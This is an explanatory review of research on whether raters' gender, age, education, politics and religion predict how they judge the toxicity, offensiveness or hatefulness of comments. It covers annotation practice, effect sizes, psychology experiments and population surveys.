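# Do age, gender, education and other demographic attributes predict how people judge the toxicity of a sentence?

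## What raters are asked, and three meanings of "predict"

Researchers who study online speech usually call a comment toxic if it is insulting, threatening, hateful or otherwise hurtful to read. Websites receive more comments than moderators can check by hand, so many use a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text. The Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely an audience is to perceive a text as toxic. Developers build classifiers from examples that people have judged. These people, known as annotators or raters, disagree a great deal. One rater can call a sentence harmless while another, following the same instructions, calls it vile.

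Researchers have tried to explain this disagreement by looking at who the raters are. They ask raters about demographic attributes such as age, gender, education, race, sexuality and religion, and often about beliefs and experiences too, such as their politics or whether they have been harassed online. These attributes are always self-reported and describe the rater, rather than the comment's author or target. If a comment insults Muslims, for example, the relevant religion is the rater's, and the target's religion matters only because some raters share it.

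### How a comment gets its label

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, used a method common in the field, but on a much larger scale than most studies. They recruited raters in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and showed each rater twenty comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan without the surrounding conversation. The main question was "How toxic do you personally find this comment?", with five answers from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". Raters answered questions about themselves at the end.

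Kumar and colleagues had five people rate each comment, as a compromise between cost and stability. They chose that number after a trial in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. The share of raters who called a comment at least moderately toxic had settled to within 10% of its final value after two ratings for 37% of the comments, and after five ratings for 78%.

Kumar and colleagues then combined each comment's five ratings by taking the median, the middle rating. They counted a comment as toxic if the median was "Moderately toxic" or higher, which amounts to a majority vote because at least three of the five raters must have chosen that level or higher. Other researchers average the ratings. Either result can serve as the comment's training label, the answer that a classifier learns to reproduce.

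Taking the median discards much of the disagreement among the five raters. One tweet called its addressee a weirdo and compared him to a lunatic. Two raters found it very toxic, one moderately, one slightly and one not at all, and the median rule labels it "toxic". If two raters answer "Extremely toxic" and three "Not at all toxic", the label is "not toxic", the same as if all five had answered "Not at all toxic". Such extreme splits are rare (0.03% of the comments), but on 85% of the comments the raters gave at least two different answers. That figure overstates the disagreement on an ordinary feed, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately oversampled comments that had divided people in a trial.

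More and more research teams now publish every individual rating with some facts about the person who gave it, which researchers need to study the effect of rater attributes. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of this kind. After filtering, the average number of raters per text ranged from 4.0 in a hate speech dataset with a three-point scale to 31.7 in an international dataset with a five-point scale. Four raters are too few to show how men and women differ over one comment, so in most datasets researchers have to pool many comments and look for a pattern across them.

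### The word in the question

Before the main survey, Kumar and colleagues had to choose which word to use with raters, and they found no agreed practice. They asked 300 people an open question about what they look for when deciding whether a post or comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic", with each person given one of the three words. After attention checks, 225 answers remained. Two coders sorted these into themes, and one answer could fall under several. Where the table gives a range, the coders' counts differed slightly.

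| What people look for | "Offensive" (72 people) | "Hateful" (74 people) | "Toxic" (79 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, demeaning or derogatory language | 42–44% | 55% | 58–62% |
| Attacks on identity, hate speech, racism | 33–35% | 39–41% | 33–34% |
| Profanity or obscenity | 21% | 12% | 19% |
| Threats or intimidation | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| Unconstructive or off-topic remarks | 3% | 0% | 9–11% |
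| None of these | 29–32% | 20–22% | 19–20% |

Kumar and colleagues chose "toxic" because it had the broadest reading. Some people in the "toxic" group said they would call a comment toxic merely because it derails a discussion, while nobody in the "hateful" group mentioned this. Profanity came up less often under "hateful" than under the other two words. The groups were small, though, and a gap of five percentage points is about four people. The trial also recorded only what people said they look for. Nobody rated the same comments under all three words, so the trial doesn't show how much ratings would change if the word changed.

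It is still reason enough not to pool results on toxicity, offensiveness and hatefulness. If older people object more to swearing, for example, an age gap could appear in ratings of offensiveness but not in ratings of hatefulness. Even specialists confuse the terms. Maurer and colleagues describe the Kumar dataset as one of offensiveness ratings, although its raters answered a question about toxicity.

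Raters can also mean different things by the single word "toxic". Those who found a comment at all toxic also ticked their reasons from a list that included insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and sexual harassment. Among comments that all five raters called toxic, all five ticked the same set of reasons in only 0.4% of cases. Calling a comment toxic is also different from wanting it removed. About 30% of the raters would not have removed any comment they saw, and a tenth of those raters had rated at least one comment "Extremely toxic".

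### Three claims that share a word

The claim that gender predicts toxicity ratings can mean three things. It can mean that women's ratings are higher or lower than men's on average, which is a claim about a mean difference. It can mean that gender accounts for a good part of the disagreement over the same texts, which is a claim about variance explained. Or it can mean that knowing a rater's gender makes a forecast of that person's rating more accurate. People often treat evidence of a mean difference as evidence for the other two claims, but it supports them only weakly.

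A simple model of a single rating shows why:

rating = the text's average + the group's shift + the person's own tendency + noise

The text's average is the average rating a broad pool of readers would give the comment. The group's shift is how far the average rating from people with a certain attribute lies above or below that. The person's own tendency is how strict or lenient this rater is compared with others in the same group. Regression models capture it with a rater intercept, a separate term for each rater. Noise is everything left over, including careless clicks and this rater's individual reaction to this comment.

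Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, use nearly the same equation but combine the personal tendency and the noise into one remainder. Nobody could tell the two apart from a single rating, because a rater who gives one comment the top score may rate everything severely or may be sensitive about that comment's subject. Only that rater's other ratings can show which.

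### A worked example

Suppose two equally large groups rate the same comment on a continuous scale. One group averages 2.0 and the other 2.2, so the comment's overall average is 2.1 and the group shifts are −0.1 and +0.1. Within each group, the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1, which covers both personal tendencies and noise. A rater from the higher group who is strict by nature (+0.8) but happens to find this comment funny (−0.5) rates it 2.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the group shift is the smallest of the three adjustments to the average.

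The mean difference is 0.2. Psychologists usually divide such a difference by the standard deviation to compare studies that use different scales. Here that gives 0.2 / 1.1, or about 0.18. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the customary benchmarks for this measure, Cohen's *d*, as 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. He also warns against relying on them, since an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates would be worthwhile even with a *d* of 0.1.

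The group shifts contribute a variance of 0.1² = 0.01, and the spread within the groups contributes 1.1² = 1.21. Group membership therefore explains 0.8% of the variance (0.01 out of 1.22), and the rest is disagreement between people in the same group.

If we draw one person at random from each group, the difference between their ratings has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √(1.1² + 1.1²), about 1.56. The person from the higher group gives the higher rating 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Without knowing someone's group, the best guess of their rating is 2.1, with a typical error (the root of the average squared error) of 1.105. Knowing the group reduces this error to 1.100.

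With a thousand raters in each group, a difference of 0.2 is still statistically significant, at about four times its standard error. If we average the ratings of a hundred people from each group, the higher group's average will exceed the lower group's about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues make the general argument that averaging reduces the variance from personal tendencies and noise in proportion to the number of raters, while the difference between groups stays the same. A difference of 0.2 can therefore help estimate what a population thinks even if it is useless for guessing one person's answer. For a comment close to the cutoff, large panels from the two groups may even produce different labels.

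The invented numbers are close to real ones. In three datasets, with ratings reduced to offensive or not offensive, Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people who had judged the same text. In two of the datasets, the maximum was below 3%. Two raters agreed 63–71% of the time overall, and belonging to the same demographic group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

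In theory, the share of variance a group explains equals the reduction in a forecaster's average squared error from knowing the group, so both are 0.8% here. In practice they differ, because the forecaster has to estimate the group's shift from limited data and may get it wrong, or may already know something that makes the group redundant. Someone who has seen fifty earlier ratings by the same person knows how strict that person is, whatever the cause, and gains little from learning her age.

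### Odds ratios and AUC

Many studies reduce the scale to a yes or no and report an odds ratio. The odds of a "toxic" verdict are the number of "toxic" verdicts divided by the number of other verdicts, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by those of a reference group. If 30% of the reference group's verdicts are "toxic", its odds are 30 to 70. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the other group's odds are 45 to 70, so 39% of its verdicts are "toxic". That is 1.3 times the reference group's rate, although readers often take the odds ratio to mean 1.5 times.

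The AUC is a better measure of individual prediction. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen toxic case than to a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect sorting gives 100%. In the example above, with two groups of equal size, predicting from the rater's group alone gives an AUC of about 55%.

Geneticists have met the same problem with disease. Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues (2009), in *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, considered a yes-or-no genetic marker that 80% of patients carry. If its odds ratio is 1.5, about 73% of healthy people carry it too, and the AUC is 54%. At an odds ratio of 10, far higher than most such studies find, the AUC is 76%. They also cite a study of heart disease in which nine genetic variants were strongly linked to cholesterol levels, with *p*-values as low as 10⁻²⁹. Adding the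 variants to the usual risk factors left the AUC unchanged at 80%. The same arithmetic applies to raters. Likewise, a toxicity classifier already uses the text, so a rater's age helps only if it improves on predictions made from the text alone.

### Shifts that depend on the text

A group's shift may vary from comment to comment, although the simple model treats it as constant. For example, women might rate insults against women half a point higher than men do, and insults against men half a point lower. The average gap between women and men over an even mix of both kinds would then be zero, but gender would still help predict the rating of every comment. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (here gender) depends on another (the target of the insult). Wang and colleagues allow for it by letting the shift vary with both the text and the rater's profile.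 An attribute can therefore matter even when a study finds no average gap, because opposite shifts may have cancelled out across a mixed set of comments.

### The ecological fallacy

Inferring what one person thinks from the average of that person's group is called the ecological fallacy. The idea goes back to *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), in which the sociologist Robinson used figures from the 1930 United States census. Among individuals, foreign birth and illiteracy had a weak positive correlation of +.118, so immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate. Across the states, the correlation was −.526 (about −.46 after a later correction of the data), so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population could read. Robinson's general point was that a state's totals show how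 many residents are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both, so many different individual patterns fit the same totals.

Unlike Robinson's contemporaries, researchers who study raters have the individual ratings and can check them, but it is still tempting to infer a person's judgments from a group average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) note, for example, that white raters may on average be more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but that this does not mean every white rater does so. They add that group attributes can still help as base rates, which give a starting guess when nothing else is known about a person. Such a guess is not a fallacy as long as the forecaster remembers how weak it is. In the worked example, the best guess for a stranger from the higher group is 2.2, which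 will be wrong by almost a full point on average.

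## Psychology experiments on offensive words and hate speech

Psychologists were comparing how men and women react to offensive remarks long before engineers built toxicity classifiers. Participants in these studies typically report how a single word makes them feel, decide whether an act counts as harassment or prejudice, or say whether they agree that words can do lasting damage. They are seldom asked to rate how toxic a comment is, but their answers are still useful because psychologists often also measure empathy, moral values and other traits that might explain why two groups differ.

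### Gender

Much of the evidence on gender comes from research on sexual harassment. American courts traditionally asked whether a "reasonable person" would find a workplace hostile. From 1991, some asked about a "reasonable woman" instead, assuming that men and women judge the same conduct differently. Rotundo, Nguyen and Sackett (2001) tested this assumption in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Differences in Perceptions of Sexual Harassment*, which pooled 62 studies in which 33,164 participants judged whether behaviours were sexual harassment. Women were more likely to say they were (Cohen's *d* = 0.30). This means that a randomly chosen woman gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time, and that gender explains about 2% of the variance. Rotundo and colleagues concluded that the difference was real but gave little support to the "reasonable woman" standard.

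They also sorted the behaviours into seven types and calculated the gap for each.

| Type of behaviour | Example | Gap between women and men (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory attitudes to a sex in general | Sex-stereotyped jokes | 0.34 |
| Derogatory attitudes aimed at the target | Belittling the target's competence | 0.33 |
| Pressure for dates | Repeated requests to go out | 0.28 |
| Sexual propositions | Proposing an affair | 0.18 |
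| Physical sexual contact | Kissing the target | 0.36 |
| Physical non-sexual contact | A congratulatory hug | 0.14 |
| Sexual coercion | Sexual bribery | 0.18 |

Jokes and belittling remarks are the behaviours most like a toxic comment, and they belong to two of the three types with the widest gaps between men and women. Rotundo and colleagues attribute these gaps to ambiguity. Men and women differ little on clear cases, since most people of either sex agree that sexual bribery is harassment and that a congratulatory hug is not. Sexual touching doesn't fit this explanation, because it is fairly extreme but produced the widest gap. Rotundo and colleagues suggest that some men see it as flattery while women see it as a threat. If the ambiguity explanation also holds for online comments, gender should matter most for borderline comments and very little for those that are plainly vile or harmless.

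The average gap between men and women has been consistent across reviews. *Gender and the definition of sexual harassment*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies, found a correlation of .16 between gender and breadth of definition, equivalent to a *d* of 0.33. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *An Updated Examination of Gender Differences in Sexual Harassment Perception*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) pooled 72 results from newer data on 27,767 people and also found a *d* of 0.33. None of the factors they examined reliably changed the size of the gap. They then ran a new survey using the questionnaires from two older studies. Men and women both saw more harassment than those in the older studies had, but the gap between them was the same.

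Women and men differ by a similar amount in how broadly they use words such as "bullying" and "prejudice". *Concept Creepers*, by Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, describes "concept creep", the broadening of harm-related concepts over recent decades. To measure how broad an individual's concepts of harm are, McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, wrote short scenarios about possible bullying, prejudice, trauma and mental disorder, and kept the 40 that worked best. In one, a woman in a shopping mall sees two African American men walking toward her and clutches her purse without realising it. Participants rate on a six-point scale how far they agree that this is an example of prejudice. Among 301 Mechanical Turk workers, women averaged 4.22 across all the scenarios and men averaged 4.04 (*d* of about 0.3). Gender explained about 3% of the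 variance in scores.

In *The words can harm scale*, Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked directly about speech, surveying 956 adults who closely matched the US population in age, gender and race. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements, such as "I could be left emotionally scarred by something I read", on a scale from 1 to 100. Women believed more strongly than men that words can harm, by about eight points on average (*r* = .19, *d* = 0.39). This is the widest overall gap in any of these studies, but it concerns a general belief, and someone who holds it may still find a particular comment harmless.

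Men and women differ much less in their reactions to ordinary vocabulary. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, collected ratings from 1,827 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw lists of about 350 words, without sentences, and gave their first reaction to each word on a nine-point scale. For each list, they rated either valence (how happy or unhappy the word made them feel), arousal (how excited or calm) or dominance (how much in control). Men's average valence rating was 5.13 and women's was 5.00, a gap of 0.08 standard deviations. For arousal, the averages were 4.38 and 4.10, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations. The dominance ratings did not differ significantly.

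Few individual words showed a gender gap. At a significance threshold of *p* < .01, men and women differed on fewer than 100 words for valence, fewer than 100 for dominance, and nearly 200 for arousal. Chance alone would produce about 139 significant differences in 13,915 independent tests, so there is a hint of a real difference only for arousal. However, most words had 18 to 30 raters in total, so the tests could detect only very large gaps.

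Men rated most taboo and sexual words higher than women did on all three scales, so these words made men feel happier, or less unhappy, than they made women feel. Words for weapons showed the same pattern. The difference for a single word is usually weak evidence, but the words in each category consistently differ in the same direction. Warriner and colleagues think this gender gap helps explain why valence and arousal ratings varied more for swear words than for other words with the same average. They advise researchers to take gender into account when they study sex, violence or taboo topics and to use the overall averages for most other purposes.

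The effect of the rater's gender depends on the text. An analysis of the whole vocabulary would suggest that gender hardly matters, but the exceptions are among the words that moderators deal with most. The participants were reporting pleasant or unpleasant feelings, though, so a man who minds a swear word less than a woman does may still agree with her that it is offensive.

### Age

Older people tend to believe slightly less strongly that words can harm. Pratt and colleagues found a correlation of −.10 between age and this belief. Two people forty years apart would differ by about five points out of 100 on average, while the standard deviation of scores across the sample was 21 points.

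McGrath and Haslam had also expected older people to hold narrower concepts of harm, because they had learned these concepts before the concepts expanded. They found no significant association, but their estimate was also −.10. A correlation of that size is clearly significant in a sample of 956 and falls just short of significance in a sample of 301, so the two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. The average age in McGrath and Haslam's sample was 36, and they cautioned that a 65-year-old who does piecework online may not be typical of people that age.

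Warriner and colleagues compared word ratings from participants younger and older than 30. The younger group gave slightly higher ratings on all three scales, averaging 5.10 against 5.04 for valence and 4.31 against 4.13 for arousal. Because only 12% of participants were 50 or older, and the analysis grouped 31-year-olds with 70-year-olds, it would have missed much of any difference between people in their twenties and pensioners. Unlike the gender differences, which clustered in words related to sex and violence, the age differences did not fall into a recognisable category of words.

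Pratt and colleagues describe three possible explanations for a correlation with age. People born later may have grown up with broader ideas of harm and may keep them for life (a cohort effect). People may become harder to upset as they get older, whatever their generation (an age effect). Attitudes may also have shifted in everyone at once (a period effect), which would change the averages without necessarily creating a gap between young and old. A survey taken at one time cannot separate the first two. The repeated questionnaires of Zhou and colleagues show that judgements of harassment have changed over time, but this could be because people changed their minds or because newcomers were stricter. If an age gap is a cohort effect, today's 30-year-olds will still have broad concepts of harm at 60, so a correction for 60-year-olds estimated now will be wrong by then.

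### Education

Education was almost uncorrelated with people's views of harm in two studies. McGrath and Haslam predicted that more educated people would hold broader concepts of harm, partly because of the argument that recent college students are unusually sensitive to it, but the correlation was −.02. Pratt and colleagues found a correlation of .03 between education and the belief that words can harm. With 956 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.03 to .09, and even at the upper end education would explain less than 1% of the variance.

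The word ratings do not establish a consistent direction for differences by education. Warriner and colleagues write that less educated people gave higher ratings on all three scales, but their table shows this only for dominance. In the table, people with at least an associate's degree gave higher average ratings than the others for valence (5.10 versus 5.04) and arousal (4.28 versus 4.14). The differences are tiny whichever version is right.

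Education may matter in combination with age. Among people with less education, younger people gave noticeably higher valence and arousal ratings than older people, while among those with more education, age made little difference. For dominance ratings, age mattered only in the more educated group. Warriner and colleagues had not predicted either pattern, and most interactions reach statistical significance with hundreds of thousands of ratings, so these findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

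Another way to look for group differences is to correlate two groups' average ratings of the same words. If an attribute affects how people rate words, the correlation should be lower. For valence, the correlations were .79 between men and women, .82 between older and younger people, and .83 between the two education groups. For arousal, they were .52, .50 and .47. These lower correlations are more likely to come from noise than from group differences, because they are about equally low for all three attributes. Each group's average for a word often came from only ten or so people, and people vary a great deal in what they find exciting.

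### Proposed explanations

A demographic attribute almost certainly affects ratings through intermediate causes, which researchers call mediators. For example, women may rate a remark as more harmful because they are more empathetic on average, or because they have been the target of more such remarks. To test a mediator, researchers have to measure it and check whether the gap between groups shrinks among people with the same level of it. Many explanations of demographic gaps have not been tested this way.

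Empathy could plausibly explain part of the gender gap in the belief that words can harm, but hardly all of it. Pratt and colleagues found that the belief correlated at .32 with empathic concern, which is how readily a person feels compassion for people in trouble. Empathic concern therefore explains about 10% of the variance in the belief, compared with about 4% for gender. Pratt and colleagues did not test whether empathy accounts for the gender gap, but their figures limit how much it could explain. For empathy to explain the whole gap, gender and empathy would have to correlate at .59, since .59 multiplied by .32 gives the correlation between gender and the belief (.19). Women would then score almost one and a half standard deviations higher than men on empathy, far beyond the usual benchmark for a large difference.

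McGrath and Haslam asked participants how much weight they give to suffering when they decide whether something is right or wrong. This "harm-based morality" correlated at .44 with holding broad concepts. After controlling for it, along with politics, sensitivity to injustice and general looseness with categories, the gap between women and men in breadth of concepts shrank from 0.18 to 0.12 points on the six-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.23. These traits may therefore account for about a third of the gap, but the estimate is imprecise, and the regression cannot show that the values came first. In *Broad concepts of sexism predict polarized moral judgments of victims and perpetrators*, Chan and Haslam (2019) measured how broadly 201 Americans defined sexual harassment and gender discrimination, and found that harm-based morality was the strongest predictor of broader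 definitions.

A second proposal is that groups differ in how they weigh free speech against preventing harm. The evidence for this is indirect. In the data of Pratt and colleagues, people who believed that words can harm were more likely to support top-down censorship (a correlation of .52) and to think it important to silence harmful views (.36). These questions measure the wish to restrict speech rather than how much a person values free speech in general, and they can't show whether valuing free speech shapes the perception of harm or results from it.

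Politics is a stronger predictor than any of the three demographic attributes. Liberalism correlated with the belief that words can harm (.29) and with broader concepts of harm (.40). *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right* covered a wider range of topics, including terrorism, sexual deviance and personal responsibility, and found evidence that liberals and conservatives both hold broad concepts on the subjects that matter to their politics. McGrath and Haslam asked only about bullying, prejudice, trauma and mental disorder, and other topics might have produced a much weaker correlation with liberalism, or even a negative one.

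A third explanation is that women and racial minorities personally experience more verbal abuse and so learn that words can hurt. Pratt and colleagues list this as one of several possible explanations for their results, which include an eleven-point gap between Black and white participants, wider than the gap between women and men. But they relied on earlier research for the claim that these groups experience more abuse, and did not ask their own participants about it.

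McGrath and Haslam's results fit the idea poorly. People who are quick to feel unjustly treated did not hold broader concepts of harm (.03), although an earlier study with a cruder scale had found that they did. People who are upset by injustice to others held slightly broader ones (.18). However, sensitivity to injustice is different from a history of abuse. Pratt and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as vulnerable to trauma believed more strongly that words can harm (.40), but this correlation is hard to interpret because some of their ten statements are about being hurt by words.

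*Explaining Perceptions of Racist Speech* measured people's experience of racist speech as well as their judgements of it. In the first part, 614 participants rated the harm of real slurs against African, Asian or Hispanic Americans. Of the three theories compared, social identity (people's attachment to the groups they belong to) predicted the ratings best. In the second part, the researchers divided 36 Asian Americans by how much exposure they had had, and reported that exposure mediated both the harm they perceived and their desensitisation, the dulling of a reaction through repetition. Familiarity with abuse may therefore make a person more alert to it or more hardened. A sample of 36 is too small to settle which effect is stronger. Even with two equal groups of 18, the study would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more often than not.

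The last explanation, that each generation learns its own norms of swearing, has the least evidence, though it sounds plausible. Of the researchers discussed here, only Warriner and colleagues collected ratings of swear words from people of known ages, and they found no cluster of taboo words on which young and old disagreed. They did not ask what language participants had heard at home or at school. Without such a measure, appealing to generational norms only restates the age gap and does not explain it.

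Some of the variation between people reflects how broadly they apply categories in general, rather than how they think about harm. McGrath and Haslam asked participants 17 questions about borderline members of everyday categories, such as whether chess is a sport and whether yeast is an animal. Those who said yes more often also saw more bullying, prejudice and trauma in the scenarios (a correlation of .22), and the link remained after controlling for morality, politics and gender in a regression. Some raters may therefore call many comments toxic partly because they apply all labels broadly.

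### From the laboratory to a comment

Many psychology studies recruit students, which makes the studies poorly suited to testing the effects of age and education. McGrath and Haslam repeated their work with 341 psychology undergraduates, who were three-quarters women and just under 20 years old on average. They left age and education out of that analysis because the students barely differed in either. Online workers are more varied, but age and education affect who signs up for online work.

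Rating single words is even less like rating comments, because a list of 350 words gives readers no context. The force of a swear word depends on who says it to whom, and *The pragmatics of swearing* (Jay and Janschewitz, 2008) set out to explain how swearing varies with the context of communication. Readers may imagine a context for themselves, and if men imagine friends joking while women imagine a stranger shouting, the two groups are rating different things.

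Rotundo and colleagues compared studies that used bare checklists of behaviours with studies that described a whole incident, to see whether extra context changes the gender gap. The average gap was almost the same, with a *d* of 0.31 for checklists and 0.29 for scenarios, but the scenario studies varied much more. They estimated that the true gap lies between 0.19 and 0.44 in most checklist studies and between −0.08 and 0.67 in most scenario studies. Added detail can apparently widen the gap, close it or slightly reverse it, depending on the story, and these effects cancel out in the average. One invented scenario is therefore weak evidence for a general claim about men and women.

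Experimenters can't randomly assign people a gender, age or education, so a gap between groups always includes the effects of whatever else differs between them. They can, however, randomly assign what participants read. *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,819 Americans, in which some participants learned about marginal examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment and others learned about severe ones. As the title indicates, a concept appears less serious when it includes milder cases. A rater who has just read a batch of mild comments may therefore judge the next comment differently from a rater who has just read a batch of threats.

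Psychologists also build their scales in ways that make demographic attributes look more predictive than they are for a single text. McGrath and Haslam started with 66 scenarios and dropped those that did not fit well with the others. This is good practice for measuring a stable trait, but it discards some of the scenarios that people react to in ways specific to the text. They then averaged each person's answers to the remaining 40 scenarios, which removes most of the noise.

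Gender explained about 3% of the variance in people's average answers across the 40 scenarios. Answers to any two scenarios correlated at only .19 on average, so a person's reaction to one is a poor predictor of their reaction to another. If gender is related about equally to every scenario, these figures imply that it explains roughly half of one percent of the variance in answers to a single scenario.

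## Population surveys and survey experiments

Most of the psychology studies recruited students or online crowdworkers, groups that include few pensioners. Polling companies set quotas so that a sample roughly matches the country's mix of ages, sexes and regions, which makes their surveys a fairer test of whether age and education predict toxicity judgments.

### A hate speech experiment in two countries

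The most informative of these studies is a survey experiment, *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, in which Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans to act as content moderators. Each person saw eight invented social media exchanges, 20,976 in all. In each exchange, one user expresses support for a group or says they belong to it, and another user replies with an attack. Respondents rated how offensive and how hateful the reply was, each on a five-point scale, and then chose what should happen to the post and its sender.

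Munzert and colleagues constructed the exchanges by varying several features. Each attack was on women, Muslim immigrants, the political left or the political right, and took the form of discrimination, vilification, insult or violence, in a moderate or an extreme version. For example, "Muslims should be banned from coming into our country" counted as moderate discrimination, and a statement that members of the group "should be killed" counted as extreme violence. The exchanges also varied in the identities of the two users, whether the attack addressed the target personally, and how the target responded.

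Each person saw a randomly chosen combination, so violent and discriminatory posts had similar mixes of senders and respondents. The difference between their average ratings therefore shows how much violent rather than discriminatory content changed people's judgements. A gap between women and men can't be interpreted causally in this way, but it is measured on the same scale.

| Comparison | Difference in hatefulness (0–100 scale) |
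|---|---|
| Extreme violence vs. moderate discrimination | 42 |
| Attack on Muslim immigrants vs. on conservatives | 7 |
| Attack on women vs. on conservatives | 4 |
| Attack on "all" members of a group vs. on "you" | 3 |
| Left-leaning vs. right-leaning respondents | 6 |
| Women vs. men | 3 |
| Age groups; education levels | No clear difference |

The scale has five answers, each 25 points from the next. Moving from moderate discrimination to extreme violence raised the rating by nearly two steps, while the gap between women and men was about an eighth of a step. If ratings of the same post had a standard deviation of 25 points, gender would explain about 0.4% of their variance, and the gap between left and right would explain about 1.4% if the two groups were equally large.

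The contrast between 42 points and 3 depends partly on which messages the researchers chose. These ranged from "Women are just different from men", which 2% of Americans and 5% of Germans found very or extremely hateful, to a call to kill women, which 83% of Americans and 87% of Germans found that hateful. With a narrower range, the effect of the message would have been smaller, while the gap between women and men might have stayed the same. But since a classifier already has the message as input, the small gaps between respondents are the relevant figures for predicting disagreement over one post.

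Munzert and colleagues found evidence that age and education have little or no effect, not just a lack of evidence for one. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data support a model with an attribute and a model without it. These favoured leaving out age (in four bands), education (in three levels), political interest and social media use. The study could still have missed a difference of a point or so. Education was also almost uncorrelated with views of harm in the psychology studies, which used a quite different method.

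The gap between women and men held across topics, so it did not come only from women's reactions to attacks on women. The effect of political leaning depended more on the text. Left-leaning respondents found attacks on women, Muslim immigrants and the left more hateful than right-leaning respondents did, but this was not true of attacks on the right. Some of the discriminatory posts endorsed policies that a conservative might support, so Munzert and colleagues repeated the comparison using only insults and threats of violence. Right-leaning respondents still gave lower ratings on average.

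### Game players aged 13 to 25

Wells, Romhányi and Steinkuehler (2025), in *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games*, also found no significant effect of education, but this result deserves less weight. They surveyed 602 players, recruited mainly through high schools and universities in the coastal southwest of the United States. Two-thirds were male and 60% were of Asian descent, so the sample doesn't represent young Americans or game players in general. Participants read statements such as "white genocide is real", covering six kinds of hate speech, and rated each from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous). Danger also differs from toxicity, since a reader may find a statement vile but too absurd to do harm.

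The average danger rating was 3.7 among players with some high school education, 3.9 among those with some college or a bachelor's degree, and 3.5 among those with graduate education. These differences explain about 1% of the variance, and ratings do not steadily rise or fall with education. In a sample this young, education level mostly reflects how far people have progressed in their studies so far, so the survey cannot show whether education matters among adults who have finished studying.

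Age had no significant effect on perceived danger either, although players aged 14 to 17 gave an average of 3.5 and both older groups 3.9. The gap was wider for misogynistic statements, at 2.6 against 3.4. Differences of this size would normally be easy to detect among 602 people, but the published averages and test statistics imply that only about fifteen participants were under 18, too few to rule out an age effect. These teenagers did report laughing at hate speech more often than older players, and that difference was significant.

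Gender did make a significant difference. Men gave an average of 3.8, women 4.0 and the 26 nonbinary players 4.3, and gender explained about 4% of the variance. The gap between men and women is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the gap in the harassment studies. Sexual orientation also made a difference, with bisexual and asexual players averaging 4.2 and heterosexual players 3.8. As with the harm scales, these attributes would probably explain less of the variance in ratings of any one statement.

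### Swearing and slurs in broadcasting

The insults that Munzert and colleagues wrote, such as "dumb" and "stupid animals", contained no swearing, so their experiment could easily have missed an age gap in reactions to bad language. Broadcasting regulators ask about bad language directly. For the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025), the polling company Verian asked 1,501 adults in New Zealand how acceptable 31 words are on television and radio. Verian set quotas for age, gender, region and ethnicity, and weighted the results to match the census.

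The table gives the share of respondents who found a word "totally" or "fairly" unacceptable. The first two columns of percentages are averages over all 31 words.

| Age | All words: men | All words: women | "Whore": men | "Whore": women | "Fuck": men | "Fuck": women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 65% | 72% | 76% | 77% | 54% | 58% |
| 30–39 | 55% | 71% | 66% | 78% | 46% | 61% |
| 40–59 | 51% | 74% | 45% | 79% | 42% | 57% |
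| 60 and over | 57% | 78% | 48% | 77% | 56% | 72% |

Age hardly seems to matter when men and women are counted together, since the average of their figures is between 62% and 68% in every age group. But the youngest men object more than other men, and the oldest women more than other women. The gap between the sexes is 7 points among people under 30 and 23 points among those aged 40 to 59. A study of average age differences would miss this interaction between age and gender.

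The pattern also depends on the word. Young men object to "whore" about as often as young women do, but among people over 60 the gap between men and women is 29 points. Men over 60 object to "fuck" about as often as men under 30, and men in between object less. Men's views of the N-word hardly vary with age, with 76% to 79% of each age group rejecting it. Each subgroup had between 76 and 245 people, so a single percentage has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 11 points. Averages over all 31 words are more reliable, but less so than averages over 31 separate surveys would be, because the same people judged every word.

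Religion predicts answers even better for some words and not at all for others. "Fuck" is unacceptable to 72% of Christians and 45% of people with no religion. Within these two groups, religion explains about 7% of the variance in answers about that word. The N-word is unacceptable to 85% of both groups, so religion explains none of the variance. A single estimate of how much religion matters for "offensive language" would therefore depend on the mix of swear words and slurs on the researchers' list.

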